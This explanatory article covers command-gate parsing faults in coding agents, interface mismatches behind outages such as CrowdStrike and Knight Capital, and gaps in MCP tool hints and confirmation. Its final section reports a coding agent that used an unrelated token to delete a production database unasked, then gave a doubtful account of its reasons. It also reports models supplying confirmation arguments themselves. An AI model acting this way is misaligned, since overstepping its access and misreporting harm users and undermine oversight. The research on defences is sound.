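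Some arguments are unknown until the command runs, such as file names expanded from a pattern, so ShellPlan checks the arguments again after expansion. It also rechecks the destination of redirected output when it opens the file, because another process may have moved a directory since the first check. ShellPlan never changes the host's sandbox, so its approvals can't cause the failure found in Codex.

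*ParseGap* proves two theorems about a formal model of this design. The first concerns single interpretation. If ShellPlan refuses a command, it starts none of the command's programs and opens none of its output files. If it accepts the command, every program it starts directly is either a step of the approved plan that has passed the later checks or one of a few fixed, read-only probes that ShellPlan uses for checking. No part of the command's text reaches a shell in either case.

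The first theorem would hold even if an approved program deleted the whole project. The second, on containment of effects, limits what the programs can do. If every step names a utility with a specification, the only processes that run are the steps of the plan, the probes, and helpers that trusted settings call for. Apart from anything those helpers write, the only writes are redirected output to permitted destinations, temporary files from sorting, and routine updates to Git's index.

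The second theorem assumes that the computer's environment variables, its settings and its programs outside the project are trustworthy. It also assumes that the utilities behave as their specifications describe, meaning they interpret their options in the same way, write no other files and start no other programs except under trusted settings. The theorem assumes this behavior rather than proving it, but people can test it. The researchers examined 1,213 options and found no remaining disagreement about which ones take the next word as a value, after an earlier round had found nine. They also tried 85 permitted Git settings with nine Git commands, and no unexpected program started. These checks apply to the installed versions of the utilities, and an update could introduce a new option.

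### What the repair stopped and what it cost

ShellPlan allowed none of the 4,174 active attack cases in the study's six collections, though some of the cases may be duplicates. It also stopped 12 of the 161 harmless commands (7.5%), fewer than any of the three strictest vendor checkers in the table.

A second experiment gave 19 tasks to ten models under four arrangements. Nine of the tasks contained an attack.

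| Arrangement | Attacks that succeeded, of 90 | Benign tasks completed, of 100 | Median checking time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | 62 | 93 | none |
| Roo Code's checker | 56 | 84 | 2 ms |
| A language model as judge | 6 | 87 | 6,062 ms |
| ShellPlan | 0 | 74 | 1.3 ms |

On net, the models completed 19 fewer benign tasks with ShellPlan than without a gate, and the four smaller models accounted for 15 of those. The six frontier models completed 56 of 60. Four of the ten benign tasks were deliberately designed to call for shell features that ShellPlan doesn't support, and these tasks also accounted for 15 of the 19. Nobody was available to approve commands during the experiment, so each request for approval became a refusal. With a person present, some of the failures would have been interruptions instead, and the success of the attacks would have depended partly on how carefully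 that person read the requests.

Recordings of agents at work give a better idea of how restrictive ShellPlan is in practice. In 48 recordings from one collection, ShellPlan accepted 343 of 456 read-only steps. In 12 recordings of the agent OpenHands, it accepted none of 108, because that agent began every command by changing the working directory, which ShellPlan doesn't support. The researchers suggest adding support for this. ShellPlan would then have to track more state, which is where Janus went wrong, but it would need only one copy of that state because it both checks and executes commands.

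Test runners are a harder problem because they execute the project's own code, and no list of permitted options can limit what that code does. When the researchers allowed a test runner, 44 of the 398 steps that ShellPlan accepted had effects outside the read-only policy, all of them from test runs. The second theorem excludes such programs. A coding agent therefore needs an independent sandbox even if its command gate is perfect.

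ShellPlan has to interpret Bash's language too, and it sometimes gets it wrong. In one case it printed different text from Bash. But the consequence of such an error is different from that of a checker's misreading, because the plan that ran was still the plan that had passed the check. The user gets a wrong result instead of an unapproved action. (A wrong result can do damage later, of course, if the agent relies on it.)

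The researchers tested their own system, mostly on attacks they had collected or written. As precautions, they froze the program before the final tests and registered their predictions for the recorded work in advance, and they reported that their prediction of no differences from Bash had failed. Their own audits found 14 kinds of security fault in two earlier versions, which makes a clean result for the third less convincing than it would be from an outside team. An audit of the frozen version found one case, in a mode that permits writing, where ShellPlan failed to recognise protected repository data. The code is not yet public, so outsiders can't repeat the tests.

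The result also covers only commands that go through ShellPlan. When the researchers connected it to Codex, it stopped all five attacks in read-only mode. They found separately that Codex could run code from an untrusted project outside the sandbox while starting up. A command gate can't prevent this because the code runs before the model has proposed anything.

### Fixes so far

The researchers reported the faults to the vendors on 22 November 2026 and are withholding the details of unrepaired ones for 90 days, until late February 2027. No vendor seems to have announced a fix in the first two weeks. Releasebot's *Codex Updates & Release Notes* (2026) lists nine releases of the Codex command-line program between 27 October and 18 November, so the figures for the tested version, 0.171.0, may soon be out of date.

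Roo Code will probably stay as it is. KIberblick's *Coding-Agenten* (2026) reports that Roo Code's developers archived the project in May, and the version ParseGap tested was the last. Continue's repository is archived too. Mistral repaired an earlier difference between Vibe's parser and Bash in September, in version 2.25.4, but ParseGap found the tree-sitter-bash fault in version 3.1.4. Repairing individual differences is still worthwhile, but the parser and the shell continue to interpret each command separately, so they can still differ in other ways.

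Agents could also stop using command text for some actions. *What a Policy Gate Can and Cannot Know* (Jing, 2026) tests a gate that checks structured actions, each with an operation, its arguments and the files or directories it will affect. Agents can supply actions in this form directly. If an agent still writes shell commands, a separate component translates them and reports any construction it can't resolve, so that the gate's decision doesn't rest on a guess. In a test of 65 commands, 25 had effects they should not have had without the gate. When the executor consulted the gate, none did, and the gate blocked no harmless commands. The gate shares some of ShellPlan's limits and has one of its own. It can't follow state from one statement to the next or detect effects outside the file system.

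Jing also found a fault unrelated to shell syntax. Two components produced the same type of structured action but gave one of its fields different roles, and the gate made opposite decisions on the same request depending on which component sent it.

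## Distributed systems whose parts share a field but not its meaning

The gate that Jing tested made opposite decisions because two components used the same field for different purposes, with no attacker or difficult syntax involved. Such faults are familiar in *distributed systems*, where programs on many computers work together by exchanging messages and files. Different teams often write the programs and update them at different times, so a field can keep its name and format while its meaning changes in only some of them. Some of the resulting failures were costly enough that companies and regulators published detailed accounts.

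### A rule with 21 inputs and a program that supplied 20

CrowdStrike's security software, Falcon, includes a *sensor* that runs on each customer's computer, partly inside the Windows kernel, where an error can crash the whole machine. Between releases of the sensor's code, CrowdStrike sends it new detection rules as data files that the existing code interprets. On 19 July 2024 one of these files crashed more than 8.5 million Windows machines, according to the technology news site The Stack. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes.

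CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to software components that made different assumptions about how many inputs, or pieces of data, a new type of rule could examine. The company had added this rule type in February to detect attacks that abuse the channels through which Windows programs communicate.

| Component | Job | Inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Definitions file | Describes the type of rule | 21 |
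| Content Validator | Checks new rules against the definitions file before release | 21 |
| Sensor code | Collects the data on each machine | 20 |
| Content Interpreter | Compares the data with the rules | Receives 20, reads whichever ones a rule asks for |

This did no harm for almost five months. A rule can specify a wildcard for an input, meaning any value will do, and the interpreter didn't need to read the 21st input if the rule had a wildcard there. All 12 automated test cases had one, as did the four rules that CrowdStrike released in March and April, which worked as expected. On 19 July it released two more rules, one of which specified something other than a wildcard for the 21st input. The interpreter looked for a 21st item in a list of 20, read whatever was next in memory, and crashed Windows by treating it as an address.

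Suppose one component gives a value v of a shared field the meaning m₁(v), and another gives it the meaning m₂(v). The components disagree only about the values in the set

M = {v : m₁(v) ≠ m₂(v)},

so a test can expose the mismatch only if it uses a value in M. For the 21st field, M contained everything except a wildcard. Twelve tests with wildcards were therefore no more informative than one, and thousands more would not have helped. The same applies to the earlier releases. Yet CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) gives those successful releases as a reason for sending out the new rules, along with "trust in the checks performed in the Content Validator".

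The validator seems to have worked as intended, using a definitions file that described the sensor incorrectly. CrowdStrike blames a logic error in the validator, but by the company's own description, the validator was meant to compare rules with the definitions file, and the rule that caused the crash complied with that file. The interpreter did have an ordinary bug, because it never checked whether the item it was trying to read was in the list. With that check, the mismatch would probably have disabled one detection rule instead of crashing customers' computers.

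Engineers added the missing check on 25 July. They also changed the sensor to supply 21 inputs, and made the program that builds the sensor verify that number. The validator was harder to fix because customers can run older versions of the sensor. Until every machine had the correction, a rule that was safe for one sensor could crash another. CrowdStrike therefore made the validator accept only wildcards in the 21st field, which were safe for both corrected and uncorrected sensors. It planned to add a more general check in August that would reject any rule that examines more inputs than the sensor supplies.

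These repairs all concern the number of inputs. CrowdStrike also made changes that could catch mismatches nobody has thought of. It now tests every new rule before release, instead of relying on one test of each type of rule, and its tests put a specific value in every field. It then sends the new rules to a small group of machines before the rest.

### One flag on eight servers

Knight Capital was a stockbroker that accounted for about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012 it lost more than $460 million because of a field that could contain only "yes" or "no". The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, investigated and gave a detailed account in its *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013).

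Knight's order router, SMARS, took customers' orders and sent smaller orders to the exchanges to fill them. Knight was adding code for a New York Stock Exchange programme that would start that day. To mark the programme's orders, Knight's developers reused a flag that had once activated a function called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left its code in place. The developers planned to delete the old code when they installed the new code, so that the flag would have only one meaning.

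Knight installed the new code in stages, starting on 27 July, but a technician missed one of the eight servers and nobody checked the work. On seven servers, "yes" now meant that the order belonged to the new programme, but on the eighth it still meant that the server should run Power Peg.

Power Peg also no longer stopped when it had filled a customer's order. It had originally done so by counting the shares traded, but in 2005 Knight moved the counting function to another part of SMARS and didn't retest Power Peg. When the market opened, the eighth server therefore kept sending orders for customers whose orders it had already filled. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to 4 million trades involving 397 million shares in 154 companies.

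Before the market opened, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails containing the error "Power Peg disabled", but nobody had designed these messages as alerts and staff generally didn't read them. Later, while trying to stop the unwanted orders, Knight removed the new code from the seven servers that had it, although that code was not faulty. Going back to the old code did not change the incoming messages. Customers' orders still arrived with the flag set, and the old code on those servers also interpreted it as a request for Power Peg.

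Knight's checks on incoming orders could not have prevented the loss, because the 212 orders were genuine. Knight needed a check on what SMARS did with them, such as a comparison of the orders leaving SMARS with those entering it. Another part of Knight's system registered that the customers' orders were complete, but it didn't pass this information to SMARS. The unwanted shares built up in an account with a $2 million limit, and senior staff saw this happening, but exceeding the limit didn't automatically stop SMARS.

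The SEC concluded that a simple double-check of the installation could have prevented the disaster. That is probably true, but the design would still have let one missed server change what an order means. If Knight had given the new programme its own flag, the eighth server would most likely have ignored it, and some customers would only have missed out on the programme. Knight agreed to pay $12 million to settle the charges, without admitting or denying the findings (SEC, 2013).

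### What "healthy" and "good" mean during a rollout

A gradual rollout limits the damage from a mismatch only if the signal to continue is reliable. *Azure Front Door* (Tiwari, Srivastava and Chawla, 2025) describes a case where it wasn't. Azure Front Door is a Microsoft service that receives web traffic for customers' sites. In October 2025, a sequence of configuration changes across two versions of its control software produced data that was incompatible with the servers handling the traffic. The rollout system sent this data out in stages and checked the servers' health at each stage. But the servers passed these checks and crashed later, during a clean-up task that ran after they had loaded the data.

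The system also saved the faulty configuration as its "last known good" copy, which it keeps for recovery. The "good" label recorded only that the servers had passed their health checks, but anyone trying to end the outage needed it to mean that the configuration was safe to restore.

Microsoft made the servers finish processing a configuration before reporting success. It also planned to give each server a separate process, called Food Taster, that loads every new configuration first and handles no customer traffic. Like CrowdStrike's later tests, this process checks the data by using it. The added safeguards slowed customers' changes, which took about 45 minutes to spread after the outage, compared with five to ten minutes before it.

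Two more Microsoft incidents show that a definition of "healthy" can be too loose or too strict (Azure, 2026). On 30 September 2026, an update system marked restarted network gateways as healthy before they had recovered their routing information. It then restarted their backups, and some customers lost their connections because neither gateway was ready. The day before, the health check for a service behind Microsoft's AI models in Sweden had been too strict. It required a connection to a database, so when the servers ran out of network connections, the system kept restarting them, which left fewer servers to handle the load. Adding capacity didn't help, and the service began to recover only when engineers removed the database requirement from the check, more than five hours after the trouble began.

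### How cloud systems disagree, and who repairs them

In *Fail through the Cracks*, Tang, Bhandari and colleagues (2023) systematically studied cases in which two independent systems fail together although each works correctly by its own specification. Of 55 incidents publicly reported by Google, Microsoft and Amazon, they attributed 11 (20%) to such failures, and these lasted a median of 106 minutes. Cloud companies usually publish reports only on their most severe incidents, and the reports often lack detail, so the 20% is a rough estimate for major outages rather than for failures in general.

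For more detail, the researchers studied seven open-source systems that companies often run together. They searched the systems' bug databases for reports of serious, resolved problems that mentioned more than one of the systems in the title or summary. They inspected a random sample of 360 of the 1,428 matching reports and found 120 failures of this kind.

| Where the systems disagreed | Failures | Kinds of discrepancy |
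|---|---|---|
| Data: tables, files and streams | 61 (51%) | Wrong assumptions about an operation (18), unsupported operations (15), confused data types (12), unspoken conventions (9), undefined values (7) |
| Management: configuration and monitoring | 39 (32%) | Ignored settings (12), settings that were wrong for the combination of systems (10), overwritten settings (6), mishandled settings (2), monitoring (9) |
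| Control: scheduling and allocating resources | 20 (17%) | Broken rules of an interface, often unstated (13), inconsistent views of the current state (5), features missing from some versions or modes (2) |

The undefined values include a file size of −1, which the storage system HDFS used for compressed files, whose size it did not report in the usual way. Spark, a data-processing system, assumed that no file could have a negative size and aborted the job. In one of the Google outages, a monitor that was no longer registered reported a usage of 0 for Google's system of user accounts. A program that allocates resources took this as the expected load and cut the system's allocation, and the outage spread to Gmail and YouTube. In both cases the receiving program treated a number that meant "no normal value" as a measurement.

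Of the 120 failures, 115 led to a change in the code. In all but one, the developers repaired the system that made the request rather than the one that answered it. They did so because the requesting system's developers have more incentive to fix the problem, and changing the answering system could break other programs that rely on it. But such a repair protects only one requester. After Spark's developers made it accept −1 as a file size, other programs reading from HDFS could still run into the same problem. In 46 of the 115 cases (40%), the change only added a check or better error handling, without changing the interaction.

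The repairs were also concentrated in a small part of the code. In 68 cases, developers changed a *connector*, a module dedicated to communicating with another system. Connectors make up less than 5% of the code, so they are a good place to start looking for mismatches. But developers had not tested them much against other systems. Only 6% of Spark's integration tests, which check whether components work together, involved another system that Spark depends on, and those tests always used one particular version of it. Tang and colleagues wrote data through Spark or the database system Hive, read it back through various interfaces of the two, and found 15 discrepancies, even though developers had already repaired many others.

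Of the 120 failures, 89 (74%) involved some kind of crash, which made them easy to notice. The researchers acknowledge that people are more likely to report a crash than a silent error, so the real share of silent errors may be larger.

### The boundary between a model and its host

An agent has a similar boundary between the language model and the host. In *Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for bugs that occur only when the model responds in a particular way and the host handles that response in a particular way. They found 255 such bugs in 3,037 bug reports from Codex, Gemini CLI and two agent frameworks, LangChain and CrewAI.

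Silent errors were the most common result, with 108 cases (42%), compared with 71 crashes (28%). Some of the silent errors began when the host shortened a long conversation and dropped information that the agent still needed. The comparison with the cloud systems is rough because the two teams used different categories and selected their reports differently. Still, a difference in this direction is unsurprising, because a conventional program often stops at a value it can't handle, whereas a model that has misread something can still produce fluent, correctly formatted text that the host accepts. Silent errors are worse for oversight than crashes because neither the host nor the user receives a warning.

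The results also suggest that mismatches are more likely when the model and host are developed separately. In 49 of the bugs, the model's reply did not fit the format that the host expected. Only ten of these came from Codex and Gemini CLI, whose makers also train the models they normally use. The other 39 came from LangChain and CrewAI, which users combine with models from many companies, even though these two frameworks accounted for only a third of all the bugs. Chen and colleagues consider joint design of model and host a plausible explanation for the difference.

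Developers often disagree with users about which side to repair. Users proposed a change to the host or complained about it in 168 of the 255 cases, but only 62 cases ended with developers adopting such a change. In 39, developers attributed the problem to the model. In most of the rest they took no clear position or didn't respond. One user, for example, reported that Codex had overwritten their edits to a file, and suggested that it record file versions before making changes. An OpenAI developer replied that the company had tried this and that the problem "needs to be addressed at the model level". Some problems may be impossible to fix in the host, but where a check in the host can work, it stays in place when the company replaces the model. Replacing the model is itself a version change that can invalidate the host's assumptions.

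*Where Agent Frameworks Fall Short* (2026) found that reported bugs in five agent frameworks were concentrated where components exchange, parse or store data, and in their configuration. *Understanding Bugs in Modern Agentic Frameworks* (2026) examined 409 fixed bugs and concluded that correct behaviour depends on contracts between agents, models and outside services, which tests of individual functions don't capture. Formal methods can make some of these contracts precise enough for a program to check.

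### Validators and policy engines have assumptions too

CrowdStrike's validator was a layer with its own built-in assumptions about the sensor, and an agent's policy engine has similar assumptions about the tools it controls. Suppose a refund tool takes amounts in cents, and a rule allows any refund below 50,000, or 500 dollars. If a new version of the tool takes amounts in dollars and nobody updates the rule, the engine will allow a refund of 49,999 dollars. Ordinary requests won't reveal the error, because a refund of 40 or 200 dollars is within the limit in either unit. The error appears only when somebody requests 500 dollars or more, and an agent may well be the first to do so, since it can produce combinations of arguments that no developer thought to test.

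New rules can also expose a mismatch inside the policy engine. On 12 June 2025, Service Control, a Google Cloud component that checks requests against policies such as quotas, crashed around the world. According to Google's report, quoted in Willison (2025), the company had introduced new checking code region by region, but no policy used that code during the rollout. Someone then added a policy with blank fields. It spread worldwide within seconds, and the new code crashed because it couldn't handle the blanks. A company that adds rules to an agent's policy engine should therefore test and release each rule as carefully as a change to the engine, and include blank, zero and extreme values in the tests.

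Such tests can't determine what a word like "approved" should mean. Doyle-Spare (2026), in *Agentic AI Governance in the Reasoning Layer*, gives the example of a bank with three systems for corporate loans. In the credit-risk system, "approved" means the loan is within the bank's appetite for risk. In the system that monitors loan conditions, it means the borrower has not breached them, and in the collateral system, it means the loan is adequately secured. An agent that works with all three could combine these meanings into one that nobody at the bank authorised, while each system records that its own requirements were met.

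Doyle-Spare, an independent practitioner in AI governance and banking controls, submitted the paper to a public consultation by the Basel Committee, which sets standards for bank supervision. It is on the Bank for International Settlements' website but is not the bank's own research. Doyle-Spare argues that this mismatch happens, but presents only hypothetical cases and no measurements. Doyle-Spare proposes scoring the difference between the agent's definition and the authorised one before the agent acts, but does not say how to calculate the score. Establishing which definition the agent is using would also be hard, since a language model may not have a single explicit one. A bank could avoid that problem by giving the three approvals different names and having a policy engine check each one. Someone at the bank would still have to decide whether to make a loan that passes all three.

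## What counts as destructive

In May 2005 Google released Web Accelerator, a program that sped up browsing by fetching pages before the user asked for them. It followed the links on whatever page the user was reading. On some sites, following one of those links deleted something. Users of Backpack, an online organiser from 37signals, found that pages they had written were disappearing.

The web's own standard supported Google. A browser normally sends a GET request when somebody follows a link, and a POST request when somebody submits a form that changes something. Under the 1999 version of the standard, GET requests should only retrieve information, so a program may treat them as "safe" and send them unasked. But "should" in such documents is only a strong recommendation, and many developers had put deletion behind ordinary links. Search engines also follow every link they find, but they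 hadn't triggered these deletions because they couldn't log in. Web Accelerator ran on the user's own computer, where the user was already logged in, so it could reach the links. Some applications showed an "Are you sure?" prompt, but the prompt was a script that ran only when a person clicked, so Web Accelerator's requests bypassed it.

Developers could fix their applications by moving deletion to POST. That settled which requests a program may send without being asked. The standard separately defined a request as *idempotent* if sending it several times has the same effect as sending it once. DELETE requests are idempotent because deleting a page a second time changes nothing more, but sending even one can be dangerous.

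### Repeating, undoing, timing and visibility

Write f(s) for the state of the world after an operation f runs in state s. Then f is idempotent if

f(f(s)) = f(s)

for every s. Another operation g undoes f if g(f(s)) = s, and the two *commute*, meaning their order doesn't matter, if f(g(s)) = g(f(s)). None of these properties implies the others. Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, give the examples of adding to a number, which commutes with other additions but is not idempotent, and deleting, which is idempotent but does not commute. (Editing a file and then deleting it leaves no file, whereas deleting it first may leave a new one.) They also separate out the moment at which an effect reaches the outside world, and how much control the caller has over that moment.

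| Call | Harmless to repeat | Possible to undo | Takes effect | Others can react to it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete a private file with no backup | yes | no | at once | no |
| Schedule the same deletion for Friday | yes | until Friday | on Friday | no |
| Add 10 dollars to a customer's balance | no | until the customer spends it | at once | yes |
| Email a job offer | no | no, though the sender can withdraw the offer | at once | yes |

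The order of these calls from mild to severe depends on which column is used. A layer that classifies calls as either destructive or not must use one column or combine several, and another layer can reasonably use a different column or combination.

In Trofimov and Novikov's main example, an agent does damage without deleting anything. The agent has 1,500 euros to book a trip. To save time, it books a 900-euro flight and a 700-euro hotel in parallel, and both calls work as intended. The total is over budget, so the agent abandons the trip and cancels the hotel, but the flight is non-refundable and the customer is left with a ticket they can't use for the planned trip. This happened because the flight booking became final before the agent had added up the cost. A price quote, or a hold that expires by itself, would have let the agent check the total first.

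### Eight ways for effects to go wrong

The trip is one of eight patterns that Trofimov and Novikov call anomalies. All of them can occur when every tool works.

| Anomaly | Example | What the tool or a shared service would have to offer |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicated | A payment call gets no reply, so the agent repeats it and pays twice | A way to recognise a repeated request |
| Missing | A payment call gets no reply, and the agent wrongly assumes it succeeded | A way to look up the outcome |
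| Orphaned | A payment call gets no reply, and the agent claims a refund for a payment that never happened | A refund that first checks for the payment |
| Residue | The agent abandons the trip but cannot cancel the flight | Cancellation, or a provisional booking |
| Premature | An offer letter goes out, and the manager then refuses approval | A preview or a hold |
| Contaminated | Invitations name a room whose reservation another part of the task cancels | Identifiers that let the agent trace what depends on what |
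| Conflicting | Two agents publish incompatible versions of one document | Something that puts the changes in order |
| Phantom | A supplier acts on an offer before the agent withdraws it | Control over who can see the offer, and when |

The three payment cases have the same cause. After a call with no reply, the program running the agent has no record of whether the payment went through. Repeating the call or giving up without a refund is wrong if it did, and carrying on or claiming a refund is wrong if it didn't. Waiting avoids the choice but never finishes the job. Better planning by the agent doesn't help, because only the tool can supply the missing fact. Callers commonly attach a unique key to each payment so that the tool can detect a repeated request.

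The supplier's case is harder because no tool can undo purchases the supplier has already made, even if the offer is withdrawn. An action can therefore be fully reversible by the tool's definition and still have consequences that can't be reversed.

Trofimov and Novikov conjecture, but have not yet formally proved, that their three sources of trouble (uncertain outcomes, task structure, and contact with outsiders) cover every case their model can represent. They also leave out tools whose declared behaviour is false, which is a problem for testing.

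### What MCP's labels can express

Since March 2025, MCP has let server developers attach four labels, called *hints*, to each tool. The protocol specifies what a host should assume when a hint is absent.

| Hint | Meaning if true | Assumed if absent |
|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool changes nothing | false |
| `destructiveHint` | The tool may do more than add things | true |
| `idempotentHint` | Repeating a call with the same arguments has no further effect | false |
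| `openWorldHint` | The tool deals with outside systems | true |

The destructive and idempotent hints apply only to tools that aren't read-only. The defaults are pessimistic in every row.

MCP has a separate hint for repeatability but none for undoing, timing or visibility. Trofimov and Novikov found that the hints could partly express only one of the eight capabilities in the table of anomalies, recognising a repeated request, and even there the hint carries no key. A later MCP feature lets a host look up the status of a long-running call, which helps with uncertain outcomes, but the call's reference number can get lost on the way back. Because "destructive" means the opposite of "additive" in MCP, a developer could truthfully mark a tool that books non-refundable flights as not destructive.

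To see how tool authors use the hints, Trofimov and Novikov took a snapshot of MCP's official registry on 27 July 2026. They asked all 9,234 servers with a remote address for their list of tools. Just over half (4,838) returned at least one tool, for a total of 98,291. Of these tools, 74.0% have at least one hint and 61.7% have all four. One publisher raises both figures because it supplied 44,227 of the tools (45.0%) and put all four hints on every one. Among everyone else's tools, 52.8% have at least one hint and 30.3% have all four.

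The destructive hint is even less informative. Tool authors set it on 65.8% of the tools, but mostly on read-only ones, where it means nothing. Only 12.9% of the tools have a destructive hint that applies. Of all the tools, 3.1% are declared potentially destructive, and about three times as many have an applicable hint that they aren't. Without the large publisher, the 12.9% becomes 11.7% and the 3.1% becomes 3.2%. The researchers called none of the tools, so the census shows what authors declare but not whether the declarations are true. It also excludes servers that run on the user's own computer, which may well differ.

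### Who asks before a destructive call

A label protects users only if some component acts on it. In MCP, the host can ask the user for confirmation before it forwards a call, or the server can use *elicitation*, which means sending a question back for the host to put to the user. In *When Neither Side Confirms*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) read the source code of hosts and servers to find out how often either happens.

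To sample servers, the researchers took the 200 most popular of 17,554 suitable code repositories in the official registry, plus 800 others at random. A program extracted 16,711 tools and flagged 1,995 as possibly destructive based on their names, labels and descriptions. Two language models from different companies then separately read the code of 366 flagged tools, and a third model settled their disagreements. The models identified 269 tools as destructive, which the researchers sorted into five tiers and weighted to represent the whole registry.

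| Tier | What the server does by default before a destructive call | Estimated share of destructive tools |
|---|---|---|
| T0 | Nothing, and the tool has no destructive label | 70% |
| T1 | Nothing, but the tool has a destructive label | 20% |
| T2 | Requires a confirmation that the model can supply itself | 8.9% |
| T3 | Asks the user, but proceeds if the host cannot relay the question | 0.2% |
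| T4 | Refuses unless a person has answered | 0.5% |

T3 fails open and T4 fails closed. An estimated 90% of destructive tools are in T0 or T1, which have no server-side confirmation (95% interval 82% to 95%). When the researchers listed every tool in 40 of the repositories, they found that their program had failed to flag 83% of the destructive ones, so the estimate depends heavily on those 40. Leaving out any one of them still gives a total between 87% and 91%. The separate estimates for T0 and T1 are less certain, and the interval for T0 runs from 43% to 88%.

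T2 is mostly ineffective as a safeguard because the tool refuses only calls that lack a confirmation argument, and the model writes the arguments. In a live check with a harmless test server, an agent asked to delete one note usually included the confirmation in its first call, before the server had asked for it. This did no harm because the user had requested the deletion, but it shows that the argument does not record a human decision.

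The 41 popular open-source hosts examined included 25 applications and 16 software development kits (SDKs), which are libraries for building agents. Seven of the applications prompt the user for approval before ordinary MCP calls. Codex CLI uses the labels to decide whether to prompt, and Qwen Code uses a language model. The other 32 hosts, 16 applications and all the SDKs, have no approval step by default. The destructive label made no difference in 39 of the 41 hosts, because seven prompt regardless of it and 32 ignore it.

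Yao and colleagues then paired each of the 269 tools with each of the 25 applications. In 60.7% of the pairs, the model can make the destructive call without approval under default settings. This figure mostly reflects the 16 of 25 applications (64%) that never ask for approval, because the servers seldom make up for the missing check. It therefore depends on which applications are in the list. Adding seven closed-source products, among them Claude Code and Cursor, lowers it to 47.5%, about the result expected if none of the seven allowed an unapproved destructive call. Every product also counts equally, however many users it has. The study measures how software behaves by default, and the share of real destructive calls that nobody approves could be much higher or lower.

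### Each side leaves the question to the other

MCP's specification recommends that there should always be a person who can refuse a tool call. It doesn't specify whether a server should proceed or refuse when the host cannot pass its request for confirmation to the user, so developers have made assumptions about each other's software. A server that controls the mapping program QGIS skips its own confirmation because, according to its instructions, "MCP clients gate destructive tool calls themselves". A server for Kubernetes, which manages programs across many machines, proceeds by default if it cannot ask. SDK makers leave approval to whoever builds an application with their SDK, and 12 of the 16 provide a way to add it.

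Each choice makes sense on its own. A server author who expects the host to ask for confirmation doesn't want to ask twice, and an SDK's developers can't know what its users will build. Yao and colleagues describe a database server whose tool for deleting a whole database asks the user first, but goes ahead without an answer if the host doesn't support the question. By default, 26 of the 41 hosts neither prompt the user nor relay the question, so on those hosts the tool deletes the database without anyone being asked. Few servers use elicitation, and of the 168 tools that elicit by default, 130 can still run when the host can't relay the question. Thirty of those proceed without confirmation, and the other 100 fall back on a confirmation that the model can give.

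Security engineers would normally recommend failing closed, and here that would break most of the system. If every destructive tool refused whenever it couldn't elicit an answer, no pair would run unapproved, but 71.0% of the pairs with applications would end in a refusal. Some of those refusals would come after the user had already approved the call in the host, because the server has no way to see that approval. Yao and colleagues suggest that hosts should be able to declare that they obtain human approval. Servers could then refuse only where nobody had asked.­

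Having every host relay elicitation would achieve little, since so few tools elicit, and would lower the unapproved share only from 60.7% to 56.7%. Changing the host's default does far more. If every host prompted for any tool without a label marking it as read-only or non-destructive, as the protocol's own defaults imply, the share would fall to 5.4%. (Across all 41 hosts, it would be at least 10.6% once the destructive tools that the program missed are included.)

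The new default would produce many more prompts. Among flagged tools that turned out not to be destructive, the share of pairs in which the application asks the user would rise from 32.5% to 82.6%. People who have to approve that many harmless calls will probably stop reading the prompts, and the study records only whether a prompt exists. Better labels would reduce the number of prompts, and the new default would give tool authors a reason to write them, though it would also tempt them to mark a tool as harmless to spare their users the interruption.

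### When the coders disagreed

The remaining 5.4% consists of tools that the study counts as destructive but that their developers apparently labelled otherwise. Some of those labels may be right. Yao and colleagues count a tool as destructive if it can irreversibly delete or overwrite data, send messages, move money or run arbitrary commands. MCP's definition excludes actions that only add something, such as sending a message, so a developer can mark an email tool as non-destructive in good faith.

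The study's coders applied "destructive" less consistently than the tiers, even with one written definition. The two language models agreed on the tier of 95% of the tools and on whether a tool was destructive for 89%. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.93 for the tiers and 0.70 for destructiveness. Two people then labelled 60 of the tools without seeing the models' answers. They matched the models' tier for 58 tools, but were sure about destructiveness for only 56 and matched the models on 51 of those.

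In all five mismatches, the models called an action destructive that the people considered reversible or harmless, such as renaming a project. The coding guide may partly explain this. It lists verbs such as "deletes" and "overwrites" and then adds, in brackets, that the effect should be hard to undo. Renaming a project overwrites its old name but is easy to undo, so a coder's answer depends on whether they follow the list or the condition in brackets.

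Five tools are too few to establish much about the concept, although the researchers estimate that about 12% of the tools they counted as destructive perform actions like these. But the difference between the two tasks has a plausible explanation. A careful reader can find a confirmation step in the code, while whether somebody can undo a deletion often depends on things outside the code, such as whether the provider keeps backups and for how long.

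### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes booking software for car-rental firms. On Friday 24 April 2026 its coding agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's *production* database, the one its customers were using. The founder described the deletion the next day, before the data was restored, in Crane, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The hosting company, Railway, replied in Abdelwahab, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*.

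The agent was working in *staging*, a separate environment for testing, when it hit a credential problem. Nobody had asked it to delete anything. It found a Railway access token in an unrelated file and used it to send Railway one request to delete a *volume*, the storage that held the database. The two accounts agree about the token and the request. The request went directly to Railway's programming interface (API), not through an MCP server, so no hint applied to it. The request identified the volume only by a code, which doesn't reveal whether the data is live.

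| Party or component | What the deletion covered |
|---|---|
| The agent, by its own later explanation | A volume in staging only |
| Crane, who had created the token | Nothing, since the token was for managing web domains |
| The token itself | Anything in the account, including deleting volumes |
| Railway's dashboard, for the same action | The volume, after 48 hours in which the user could cancel |
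| Railway's API | The volume, immediately |

The evidence for the agent's row is the weakest. When Crane asked it for an explanation afterwards, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion "would be scoped to staging only". ServiceNow's *Learnings from when an AI agent goes rogue* points out that a language model can produce a convincing account of its reasons that has little to do with what caused the action. The agent also said it had broken a rule against destructive commands, but the rule it quoted concerns Git commands, and the deletion wasn't one. The rule's author surely meant to prevent this kind of deletion, but a program that enforced the rule as written would have allowed it.

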